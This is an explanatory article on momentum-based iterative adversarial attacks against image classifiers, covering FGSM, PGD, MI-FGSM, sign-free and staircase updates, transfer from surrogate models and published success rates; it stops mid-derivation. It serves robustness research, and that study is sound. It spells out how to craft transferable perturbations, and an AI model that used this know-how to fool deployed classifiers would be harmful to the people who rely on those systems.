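# Momentum-based iterative attacks on image classifiers, and how to combine gradients from several models

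## The attack problem: surrogate models, gradients and a per-pixel budget

A momentum-based iterative attack changes an image slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. The attack alters the image in small steps, keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, and takes the direction of each step from a running total of gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's error responds to each pixel. Researchers use such attacks to test how robust classifiers are. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MI-FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues also won both attack tracks of a competition that Google Brain organised at the NIPS machine-learning conference that year, with entries that attacked several models at once. Attacking several models requires merging their gradients into a single step, and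 the order of operations (adding the gradients and then keeping only the signs, or keeping the signs and then adding) can change which way a pixel moves.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $l_1, l_2, \dots$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

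$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Most work measures how wrong the prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is its true class and $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

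The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, says how to do that. It holds one number for every pixel value, and a positive number means that a slightly higher value there would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the routine that also computes the gradients for training, delivers all of these numbers in one pass. There are a lot of them: a colour photograph of 299 by 299 points has a red, a green and a blue value at each point, which makes 268,203 entries. ("Pixel" is the usual shorthand for one such value.)

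### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, so the standard settings give them more steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

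In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients. "Black-box" is used more loosely. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker who can only observe the model's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on the NIPS contest, distinguishes two black-box cases. In one, the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the other, the attacker has no contact with the model until the finished image reaches it. Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM with the second case in mind.

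An attacker who has no contact with the target model cannot compute its gradients, so they use a surrogate, a model whose gradients they can compute. The attacker makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and then tries it on a held-out target, a model that played no part in making it. If the target also misclassifies the example, the example has transferred. The competition report gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. The usual explanation for transfer, which Dong and colleagues repeat, is that different networks learn similar decision boundaries around the same image.

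### The budget

With a large enough change anyone can fool a classifier, for instance by painting the image grey. The problem only becomes interesting with a limit on the change:

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x^*$ is the altered image, and the infinity norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The constraint thus limits the change to each pixel separately but not how many pixels change, and in practice nearly all of them do.

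The usual budget is $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0–255 scale of ordinary digital images. A pixel that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 104 to 136, and one that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255, the maximum value. Papers that rescale pixels to the range 0–1 write the same budget as 16/255, about 6% of the range.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used budgets no larger than 16/255 because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, uses five budgets, of which 16/255 is the second largest. It describes the smallest, 2/255, as near-imperceptible and the largest, 32/255, as clearly visible. A budget of 16/255 is generous, and an attack's success rate there is little guide to how it would do at 2/255.

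### One step, many steps, a random start

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, spends the whole budget at once:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as a linear function of the image. Under that approximation, moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign increases the loss as much as the budget allows. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

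The loss of a deep network is not linear, though, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Kurakin and his co-authors saw this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories). FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and then made hardly any further progress until $\epsilon$ passed 32. Their remedy, the basic iterative method or I-FGSM, takes a smaller step of size $\alpha$, computes a new gradient at the new image, and repeats:

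$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y))\right\}$$

Clipping sets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest permitted value, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same update as I-FGSM but starts from a random point inside the budget. Projection means moving to the nearest point of the permitted set, which for a per-pixel budget is the same as clipping. As the competition report points out, the name is therefore a little unfortunate, because I-FGSM also projects and differs only in its starting point.

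The random start reduces the risk of stopping at a poor local maximum. The loss has many local maxima within the budget, and a single run from the clean image finds only one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses, so a typical run does about as well as the rest. Extra starts still strengthened the attack on a network they had trained to resist attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 91.8% after 100 steps from one start, and 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%.

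Clipping to the budget has an effect only if the steps are large enough to take a pixel past it. If the attack starts at the clean image and takes $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$, no pixel can move further than $T \times \epsilon/T = \epsilon$ in total, so clipping to the budget is redundant (the limits at 0 and 255 still apply). Dong and colleagues work like this, with 10 steps of 1.6 at a budget of 16. A pixel then reaches the edge of its budget only if all ten steps have the same sign, and a single step in the opposite direction leaves it 12.8 from its original value.

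Steps larger than $\epsilon/T$ can carry a pixel past the budget, so they require projection. At $\epsilon = 16$, Kurakin and his co-authors took 20 steps of size 1, enough to overshoot by 4. Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 at $\epsilon = 8$, enough to move a pixel 14 levels. A random start makes projection necessary even with steps of $\epsilon/T$. At $\epsilon = 16$, for example, a pixel that starts 10 levels above its original value can rise only 6 more before reaching the limit.

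Take a single pixel with an original value of 120, a budget of 16 and a deliberately large step of 10. Suppose the gradient's sign at this pixel is positive twice and then negative:

| Step | Sign | Value before the clip | Value after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | + | 140 | 136 |
| 3 | − | 126 | 126 |

Without the clip at step 2, the pixel would have finished four levels higher, at 130. Clipping after each step can therefore give a different result from clipping once at the end. With three steps of 16/3, the same signs would have taken the pixel to 125.3, 130.7 and back to 125.3, all well within the budget.

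### Why anyone runs these attacks

One reason to study attacks is to measure robustness. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to its accuracy on the worst image within the budget. An attack gives an estimate of this worst-case accuracy, but an optimistic one, since a better attack might do more damage. For their most robust network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points.

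Transfer attacks can reveal weaknesses that white-box attacks miss. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave the decision boundary roughly where it was. This is called gradient masking. The model looks robust because white-box attacks that rely on its gradients fail, but it often still misclassifies adversarial examples made on a surrogate with ordinary gradients.

The other reason is training. Mądry and colleagues write the whole enterprise as one nested problem, in which $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image:

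$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation trains the network to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST, using FGSM, and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

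The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on one-step examples. At $\epsilon = 16$, its accuracy against a one-step attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but its accuracy against the iterated form of the same attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), such failures occur because the network can satisfy the training objective by curving its loss surface until the linear approximation that FGSM relies on no longer holds.

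### The puzzle of iteration and transfer

Iteration improves the attack on the surrogate, but in the same experiments with Inception networks, the iterative attack transferred less well to other models. Of the images that fooled one copy of Inception v3, a second copy with a different random initialisation also mislabelled 56% when the attack was FGSM and 46% when it was I-FGSM.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. I-FGSM fools the surrogate on more images, including difficult ones, and each of these counts against it if it fails to transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all the altered images instead, the second copy's error rates were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%. A gap remained in top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the true class is missing from the five most probable. Those rates were 28% and 17%.

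The pattern was clearer in later tests. The figures below are success rates in percent for untargeted attacks at $\epsilon = 16$, with 10 steps for I-FGSM.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | the surrogate | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| | | Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 |
| | | ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| | Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
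| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | the surrogate | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| | | VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| | | Inception v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| | | ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 |

The drop also appears in the 2026 benchmark, which includes vision transformers such as ViT that did not exist when the first of these experiments were run. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that examples made on an audio-visual model also transfer less well as the number of I-FGSM steps grows.

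The common explanation for why multi-step attacks transfer worse than FGSM is that they overfit to the surrogate. FGSM's single crude step exploits what the surrogate shares with other networks, while ten careful steps also exploit peculiarities that a held-out target does not have. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as a guess and had not investigated it. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives it some mathematical support. It proves that, for the same total step length, a multi-step attack relies more on the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply, and its pixel changes depend more on one another. Earlier work had linked such dependence to poor transfer.

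Iterating sometimes improves transfer. In the table, it helped a little from Inception v4 to Inception v3, and Dong and colleagues found the same from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3. Mądry and colleagues saw a small advantage for PGD when they transferred examples between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Among these results, iterating helped most when the attack used more than one surrogate. When Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together by averaging their logits, and held out Inception v3 as the target, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images and I-FGSM on 72.1%. Iterating hurts transfer mostly when every step follows the gradient of the same single model. Dong and colleagues first proposed taking the sign of accumulated gradients, instead of the sign of the current gradient, for this case.

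## The sign step: why it fits the budget and what it throws away

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reduce the gradient to its signs before updating the image. For a single small step under a per-pixel limit, this is provably the best update. The proof does not extend to ten steps, and since 2021 several research groups have reported stronger attacks from updates that keep some or all of the gradient's magnitudes.

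### The best single step

Write $g$ for the gradient at the current image and $d$ for the step. If the step is small, the loss changes by approximately

$$J(x + d, y) - J(x, y) \approx g \cdot d = \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Suppose that no pixel may move by more than $\alpha$ in this step. The pixels do not compete for a shared allowance, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The largest possible value of $g_i d_i$ is $\alpha |g_i|$, which a pixel reaches by moving the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Adding up the terms gives

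$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \alpha} g \cdot d = \alpha \sum_i |g_i| = \alpha \|g\|_1 \quad \text{at} \quad d = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

For the gradient $g = (3, -1, 0.1)$, the sign step is $\alpha(1, -1, 1)$, which raises the loss, to first order, by $3\alpha + \alpha + 0.1\alpha = 4.1\alpha$. A step in the gradient's own direction, scaled so that its largest entry is also $\alpha$, is roughly $\alpha(1, -0.33, 0.03)$ and raises the loss by only about $3.34\alpha$. It leaves the second and third pixels well short of their limits, although moving them further would use no more of the budget.

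The step uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel's change separately. If the budget instead limited the step's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the pixels would have to share it. The best step would then be proportional to the gradient, with most of the budget going to the first pixel.

### From one step to ten

The limit $\alpha$ on each step is the attacker's own choice. The problem itself only limits the total change to $\epsilon$, so an attack with ten steps could just as well move one pixel by $2\alpha$ in the first step and another by $0.1\alpha$. Without the per-step limit, it is no longer obvious how long a step along the raw gradient should be, and the answer decides which rule looks better:

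| Update for $g = (3, -1, 0.1)$ | Step, in units of $\alpha$ | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, −1, 1) | 4.10α |
| Raw gradient, same largest change | (1, −0.33, 0.03) | 3.34α |
| Raw gradient, same Euclidean length | (1.64, −0.55, 0.05) | 5.48α |
| Raw gradient, same average change | (2.20, −0.73, 0.07) | 7.32α |

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, match the Euclidean length. They write the loss at the end of the attack as a sum of first-order gains:

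$$J(x_T^*, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\delta_t\|_2 \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the step at iteration $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the angle between it and the gradient. A step of a given length gains most when the angle is zero. The cosine for a sign step is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2)$, where $D$ is the number of entries, and it equals 1 only if all entries have the same absolute value. In the three-pixel example it is 0.75, an angle of about 42 degrees. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, measured an average of 0.64, or about 50 degrees, over 1,000 ImageNet-style images attacked on three networks at once. Entries drawn from a bell curve would give 0.80, so in real gradients a few large entries account for more of the length than they would under a bell curve.

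This argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the budget. Suppose the gradient stays at $(3, -1, 0.1)$ for ten steps and $\epsilon = 10\alpha$. After eight steps, the raw-gradient rule with matched length is still ahead, with a total gain of $34.4\alpha$ against $32.8\alpha$ for the sign attack. But its first pixel reached the limit at step 7 and its other two move slowly, so it finishes at $35.5\alpha$, while the sign attack finishes at $41\alpha$. If the gradient never changes, no attack can beat the sign attack, because the sign attack ends in the best corner of the budget. Cheng and colleagues claim that their method's summed gain is larger overall, but they argue only qualitatively for the later steps, where clipping matters. The three-pixel case is a counterexample to their claim. They did notice that heavy clipping hurts their method, and they offer a second version that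 chooses the scale by balancing the step's length against the share of pixels clipped.

A sign-free update can therefore outperform the sign step over a whole attack only if the gradient changes along the way, as it does on a deep network. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy landscape whose peak lies inside the budget. The sign attack keeps overshooting the peak because it can only move diagonally in steps of fixed length, while steps along the gradient approach it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had already cautioned that FGSM is designed for speed rather than optimality. The derivation also concerns the surrogate's loss, and the best step on the surrogate need not be the best step on a held-out target. For both reasons, whether a sign-free update does better has to be tested experimentally. Cheng and colleagues report average gains of 11.3% for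 untargeted attacks on ordinary held-out models and 7.0% on defended ones.

### Two kinds of magnitude

The sign function discards differences in magnitude between pixels within a gradient, so the entries 3 and 0.1 both become 1. It also discards the gradient's overall scale, so $(3, -1, 0.1)$ and $(300, -100, 10)$ produce the same step.

Discarding the overall scale is mostly a convenience when the attack uses one model and only the current gradient. The scale of a cross-entropy gradient depends on how confident the network is. By the chain rule, the gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, and the weight on the true class has absolute value $1 - p_y$. That weight is 0.001 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999, and 0.9 when the probability has fallen to 0.1. An update proportional to the gradient would therefore hardly move the image at the start, while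 the network is still confident. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that raw gradient entries can be as small as $10^{-9}$, far smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. A sign step has the same size whatever the gradient's scale.

The overall scale begins to matter once the attack adds gradients together, because a gradient a hundred times larger than another will all but determine the sum. This applies to gradients from successive steps in a momentum buffer and to gradients from several surrogates. (Taking each surrogate's sign before adding erases both kinds of magnitude for every surrogate.)

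Most of the sign-free methods restore only the differences in gradient magnitude between pixels. They rescale the gradient at every step, so multiplying it by a hundred still doesn't change the step. Raw gradient descent also keeps the overall scale.

### Small entries and unreliable signs

The usual complaint about the sign step is that it moves a pixel by the full $\alpha$ even when the gradient entry is close to zero and its sign is unreliable. Suppose a held-out target's gradient equals the surrogate's plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at every pixel. The two models practically never disagree about the sign where the surrogate's entry is 3, but they disagree about 2% of the time where it is −1 and 42% of the time where it is 0.1. The sign step moves all three pixels by the same amount. Signs can also flip between steps on one model, because a small change to the image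 is enough to flip an entry of 0.1 but not an entry of 3.

In *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?* (2021), Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues use this to explain why momentum helps. They observe that gradient entries spread over a wide range but cluster near zero, so a large share of the pixels are like the third one here. Summing gradients over several steps gives these pixels a steadier sign. They present this as an intuitive explanation, supported mainly by the indirect evidence that attacks do better when they weight pixels by their gradients.

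The explanation is incomplete, because a wrong sign at a weak pixel also does little damage. If the noise averages to zero, moving the third pixel up still gains $0.1\alpha$ on the target on average, and the sign step remains the best single step in expectation. Unreliable signs can do real harm only if the loss is curved. Presumably, thousands of weak pixels each move a full step for almost no gain, and together they carry the image to a point where the gradient at the important pixels has changed.

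### Cut&Norm

Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues designed an update that can range from the sign step to a fully proportional one. Each iteration of Cut&Norm works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ and find a chosen percentile of its absolute values, $t$.
2. Cut every entry above $t$ down to $t$, and raise every entry below $-t$ to $-t$.
3. Divide the result by the mean of its absolute values.
4. Multiply by $\alpha$, add this to the perturbation so far, and clip the perturbation to $\pm\epsilon$.

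With a very low threshold, nearly every entry becomes $t$ or $-t$, and the division in step 3 turns it into 1 or −1, which is the sign step. With a higher threshold, more of the entries keep their relative sizes. The attack generally improved as the threshold rose, and in most cases it was best with no cut at all. The final method therefore drops step 2:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{\pm\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_t}{\text{mean}(|g_t|)}\right)$$

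Dividing by the mean gives every step the same average change as a sign step. The paper presents this as a fair basis for comparison, but it favours the mean-divided step, which increases the linearised loss $1/\cos^2\theta$ times as much as a sign step, where $\theta$ is again the angle between the gradient and its sign. With the measured cosine of 0.64, the factor is about 2.4 before any clipping.

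The main experiment is a targeted attack on 1,000 images, with $\epsilon = 16$ and ten steps of 1.6. It uses four networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. Each network in turn is the held-out target, while the other three serve as surrogates with their logits averaged. The table gives the targeted success rate on the held-out network, in percent, averaged over the four choices. Input diversity transforms the image at random before computing the gradient. The translation method optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image.

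| Added techniques | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Sign-free update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Translation | 1.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Input diversity | 9.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Input diversity and translation | 11.8 | 22.6 | 28.5 |
| Both, with a loss designed for targeted attacks | 15.2 | 29.2 | 35.2 |

The sign-free update has no momentum and still beats MI-FGSM in every row, with less than half the average pixel change. The gap is wider on adversarially trained networks. With eight surrogates, input diversity and translation, the average success rates on the held-out network were 11.1% for I-FGSM, 14.1% for MI-FGSM and 37.1% for the sign-free update. These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 17.7% and 40.2% for the last two. Without the added techniques, none of the three attacks exceeded 0.1% on these networks.

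ResNet-152 is an exception to the averages. When it was the held-out model, MI-FGSM did better in four of the five rows, for example by 14.1% to 11.7% with input diversity and translation. In the plain setting, the margin was a single image. ResNet-152 is the only one of the four networks without Inception modules, so it resembles its surrogates least. It is only one target, but it is also the case closest to a real transfer attack.

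With input diversity and translation, the sign-free update also succeeds more often on the surrogates themselves, averaging 91.5% compared with 76.4% for MI-FGSM. Some of its advantage on held-out models may therefore come from faster progress in a short attack. Ten steps is very few for a targeted attack, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 300.

### Raw gradient descent

Although proportional updates work well, people had tried raw gradients before and given up on them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. The obvious way to remove the sign from PGD is to add $\alpha g$ to the perturbation and clip the result at every step. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, at $\epsilon = 8/255$, and tuned the step size separately for each method. The network's accuracy under each attack is given below in percent (lower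 means a stronger attack).

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the sign | 65.51 | 52.80 | 46.74 | 43.84 | 43.19 |
| PGD with the raw gradient | 58.74 | 50.36 | 46.70 | 44.98 | 44.54 |
| Raw gradient descent | 55.65 | 47.58 | 45.14 | 43.40 | 42.88 |

PGD with the raw gradient leads sign-based PGD for the first three steps and then falls behind, as in the three-pixel example. After seven steps, 86.9% of pixels had reached the edge of the budget with the sign step, compared with 59.1% with the raw gradient. Many of the remaining pixels in the raw-gradient run still had perturbations close to zero.

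Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much one step can increase the loss of a network with one hidden layer. The bound grows with the size of the change to the pixels, and they conclude that the sign step succeeds because it changes pixels more. However, the bound only limits the increase, so a larger change won't necessarily raise the loss more.

The other cause they identify is the clip after each step. For example, a pixel with a budget of 16 might receive raw updates of +40, −10 and −10. If the attack clips after each one, the pixel's total change goes to +16, then +6, then −4. The pixel ends below its original value, although the updates sum to +20, because the clip removed 24 of the first update's 40.

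Their remedy, raw gradient descent, keeps a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation. The attack computes the gradient at the clipped image but adds it to the unclipped copy:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \nabla_x J\big(x + \text{Clip}_{\pm\epsilon}(\delta_t),\, y\big)$$

In the example, the unclipped value goes from 40 to 30 to 20, so the pixel stays at +16 throughout. The attack clips $\delta$ once more at the end to produce the final image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), instead gives a formula for raw gradient descent that projects the image back into the budget at every step and starts the next step from there. Yang and colleagues found this design to be at fault.

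In white-box attacks, raw gradient descent improves only slightly on PGD. Across the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested, seven steps of raw gradient descent lowered accuracy by at most about 1.2 points more than seven steps of PGD. The gap shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 10 to 20. Replacing only the first two steps of a 100-step PGD-based attack with raw gradient descent lowered the final accuracy by at most a third of a point. The benefit seems to come early in the attack.

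The transfer results are stronger. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and $\epsilon = 16/255$, switching from PGD to raw gradient descent raised success on a held-out Inception v3 from 44.0% to 54.6%, and on VGG-19 from 72.7% to 80.6%. Better progress on the surrogate cannot explain these gains, since both attacks fooled it on more than 99% of images. PGD with the raw gradient reached only 35.0% and 50.0% on the same two targets. Oddly, it beat ordinary PGD on all three adversarially trained ImageNet targets. On a robust ResNet-50, for instance, it reached 26.8%, compared with 22.0% for ordinary PGD and 27.5% for raw gradient descent.

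These transfer comparisons all use PGD as the baseline, but MI-FGSM would have been more informative. Starting from zero, the unclipped copy after $t$ steps is $\alpha$ times the sum of all the gradients, $\delta_t = \alpha(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{t-1})$, which is a momentum buffer without decay. With a very large $\alpha$, nearly every pixel would be at the edge of its budget, on the side given by the sign of its accumulated gradient. Raw gradient descent therefore both removes the sign step and adds accumulation, so a comparison with PGD doesn't show how much each change contributes.

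### The staircase sign method

The staircase sign method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues is a compromise. It keeps the sign and gives each pixel a weight that depends on the rank of its gradient entry. At every step, the attack sorts the absolute values into $K$ groups of equal size and assigns the weights

$$\frac{1}{K}, \; \frac{3}{K}, \; \frac{5}{K}, \; \dots, \; \frac{2K - 1}{K}$$

from the weakest group to the strongest. Each pixel then moves by $\alpha$ times its weight in the direction of its sign. The weights average 1, so the average change is the same as for a sign step. With $K = 3$, the gradient $(3, -1, 0.1)$ gives the step $\alpha(1.67, -1, 0.33)$. The experiments use $K = 64$, so a pixel in the weakest group moves by $\alpha/64$ and one in the strongest by almost $2\alpha$. No pixel can exceed $2\alpha$ in a step, however large its gradient, which avoids the very long moves that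 a few extreme entries cause under a proportional update.

The weights raise the average cosine between the step and the surrogates' gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do not aim for a cosine of 1, because that would overfit to the surrogates. The step's cosine with the held-out target's gradient also rises, by 37.8% on average.

They ran targeted attacks on the same four networks as in the Cut&Norm experiment, with 20 steps of 0.8. Average success on the held-out model, in percent, was:

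| Base attack | With the sign | With staircase weights |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 10.5 | 21.4 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 20.4 | 26.2 |

The weights more than triple the success rate of I-FGSM but barely change that of MI-FGSM. The pattern is the same for untargeted attacks from Inception v3, where the weights raised the success rate over eight held-out models from 18.0% to 25.8% for I-FGSM and only from 37.4% to 39.1% for MI-FGSM. One would expect this if momentum and the weights both correct for unreliable signs at weak pixels, since using one would leave little for the other to correct. Momentum is more effective here, since MI-FGSM with plain signs beats I-FGSM with staircase weights in both settings.

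With input diversity, the staircase weights and momentum no longer look like substitutes. Random transformations make each gradient noisier, and in the table above, each method roughly doubles the success rate on its own, and using both raises it further. Against adversarially trained networks, however, adding momentum lowered the staircase weights' success rate. With eight surrogates, input diversity and translation, the staircase weights reached 29.6% on the held-out network without momentum and 25.0% with it, while momentum raised the ordinary sign attack from 12.1% to 14.4%.

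## Momentum: how adding up gradients steadies the sign

MI-FGSM still takes sign steps, but it uses the sign of the momentum buffer, a running sum of all gradients so far, instead of that of the current gradient. In the original experiments, this roughly doubled the success rate on held-out targets. Researchers still disagree about why, and later tests suggest that the usual ten-step comparison overstates the gain.

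### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the budget $\epsilon$, the number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$, and sets the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. The buffer $g_0$ starts at zero and the image $x_0^*$ starts at the clean image. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Divide it by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1.
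3. Multiply the old buffer by $\mu$ and add the normalised gradient.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the new buffer.

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

With $\mu = 0$, the buffer holds only the current gradient and the attack is I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, the buffer is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients. For values in between, a gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$. The idea comes from Polyak's 1964 momentum method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding past gradients to each step. Polyak's steps are proportional to the buffer, whereas MI-FGSM's steps use only the signs of its entries.

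The momentum buffer barely increases the running time. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) timed ten-step runs at 20.7 seconds for I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds for MI-FGSM.

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, the step size is 1.6, and the pixel's normalised gradient entries over five steps are 3, −1, 2, −1 and 1 (in millionths). This example uses the same gradients for both methods, although in a real attack the two would soon reach different images with different gradients.

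| Step | Gradient entry | Pixel under I-FGSM | Buffer, μ = 1 | Pixel under MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 121.6 | 3 | 121.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 120.0 | 2 | 123.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 121.6 | 4 | 124.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 120.0 | 3 | 126.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 121.6 | 4 | 128.0 |

I-FGSM moves back and forth and ends one step from where it began. MI-FGSM moves up at every step because neither negative gradient entry is large enough to cancel the sum accumulated before it.

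### What the L1 normalisation does

I-FGSM needs no normalisation, but a sum of gradients does, because the gradient grows as the surrogate loses confidence in the true class. Other things being equal, it grows 900-fold as the probability of that class falls from 0.999 to 0.1. Without normalisation, the gradients from the first steps would contribute almost nothing to the sum once the surrogate lost confidence. Dong and colleagues noticed that the gradient's scale varies between iterations, so they divide each gradient by its norm.

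The choice of norm matters little. The competition report by Kurakin and colleagues notes that other norms also work, and the team's winning targeted attack divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead. This 2017 attack also kept some of the gradient's magnitude instead of taking a pure sign step. It rounded each buffer value to the nearest whole number and limited the result to the range −2 to 2, so a pixel with a weak value did not move and one with a strong value moved two steps.

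Normalisation gives every iteration the same weight, but it does not balance the surrogates within an iteration. Suppose an attack averages the losses of two surrogates whose gradients at two pixels are $(6, -3)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The combined gradient is $(2.5, -0.5)$, and dividing by its $L_1$ norm of 3 gives $(0.83, -0.17)$. Both signs still match the first surrogate's gradient. The division scales every entry of the combined gradient by the same factor, so it cannot change how much each surrogate contributed.

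### How often the sign is wrong

A simple model shows how much a sum can help. Suppose that the gradient at one pixel is a constant $m$ plus noise, that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and that it is independent from step to step. The sign of a single gradient is wrong, meaning opposite to the sign of $m$, when the noise outweighs $m$:

$$P(\text{wrong after 1 step}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

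Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Dissecting Adam* (2017), a paper on training neural networks, gives the equivalent formula for the chance that the sign is right. In training, the noise comes from computing the gradient on a random batch of examples. An attack on a fixed network has no such randomness, so the noise here stands for how the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

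With $\mu = 1$, the sum of $T$ gradients has mean $Tm$. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{T}\,s$. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$:

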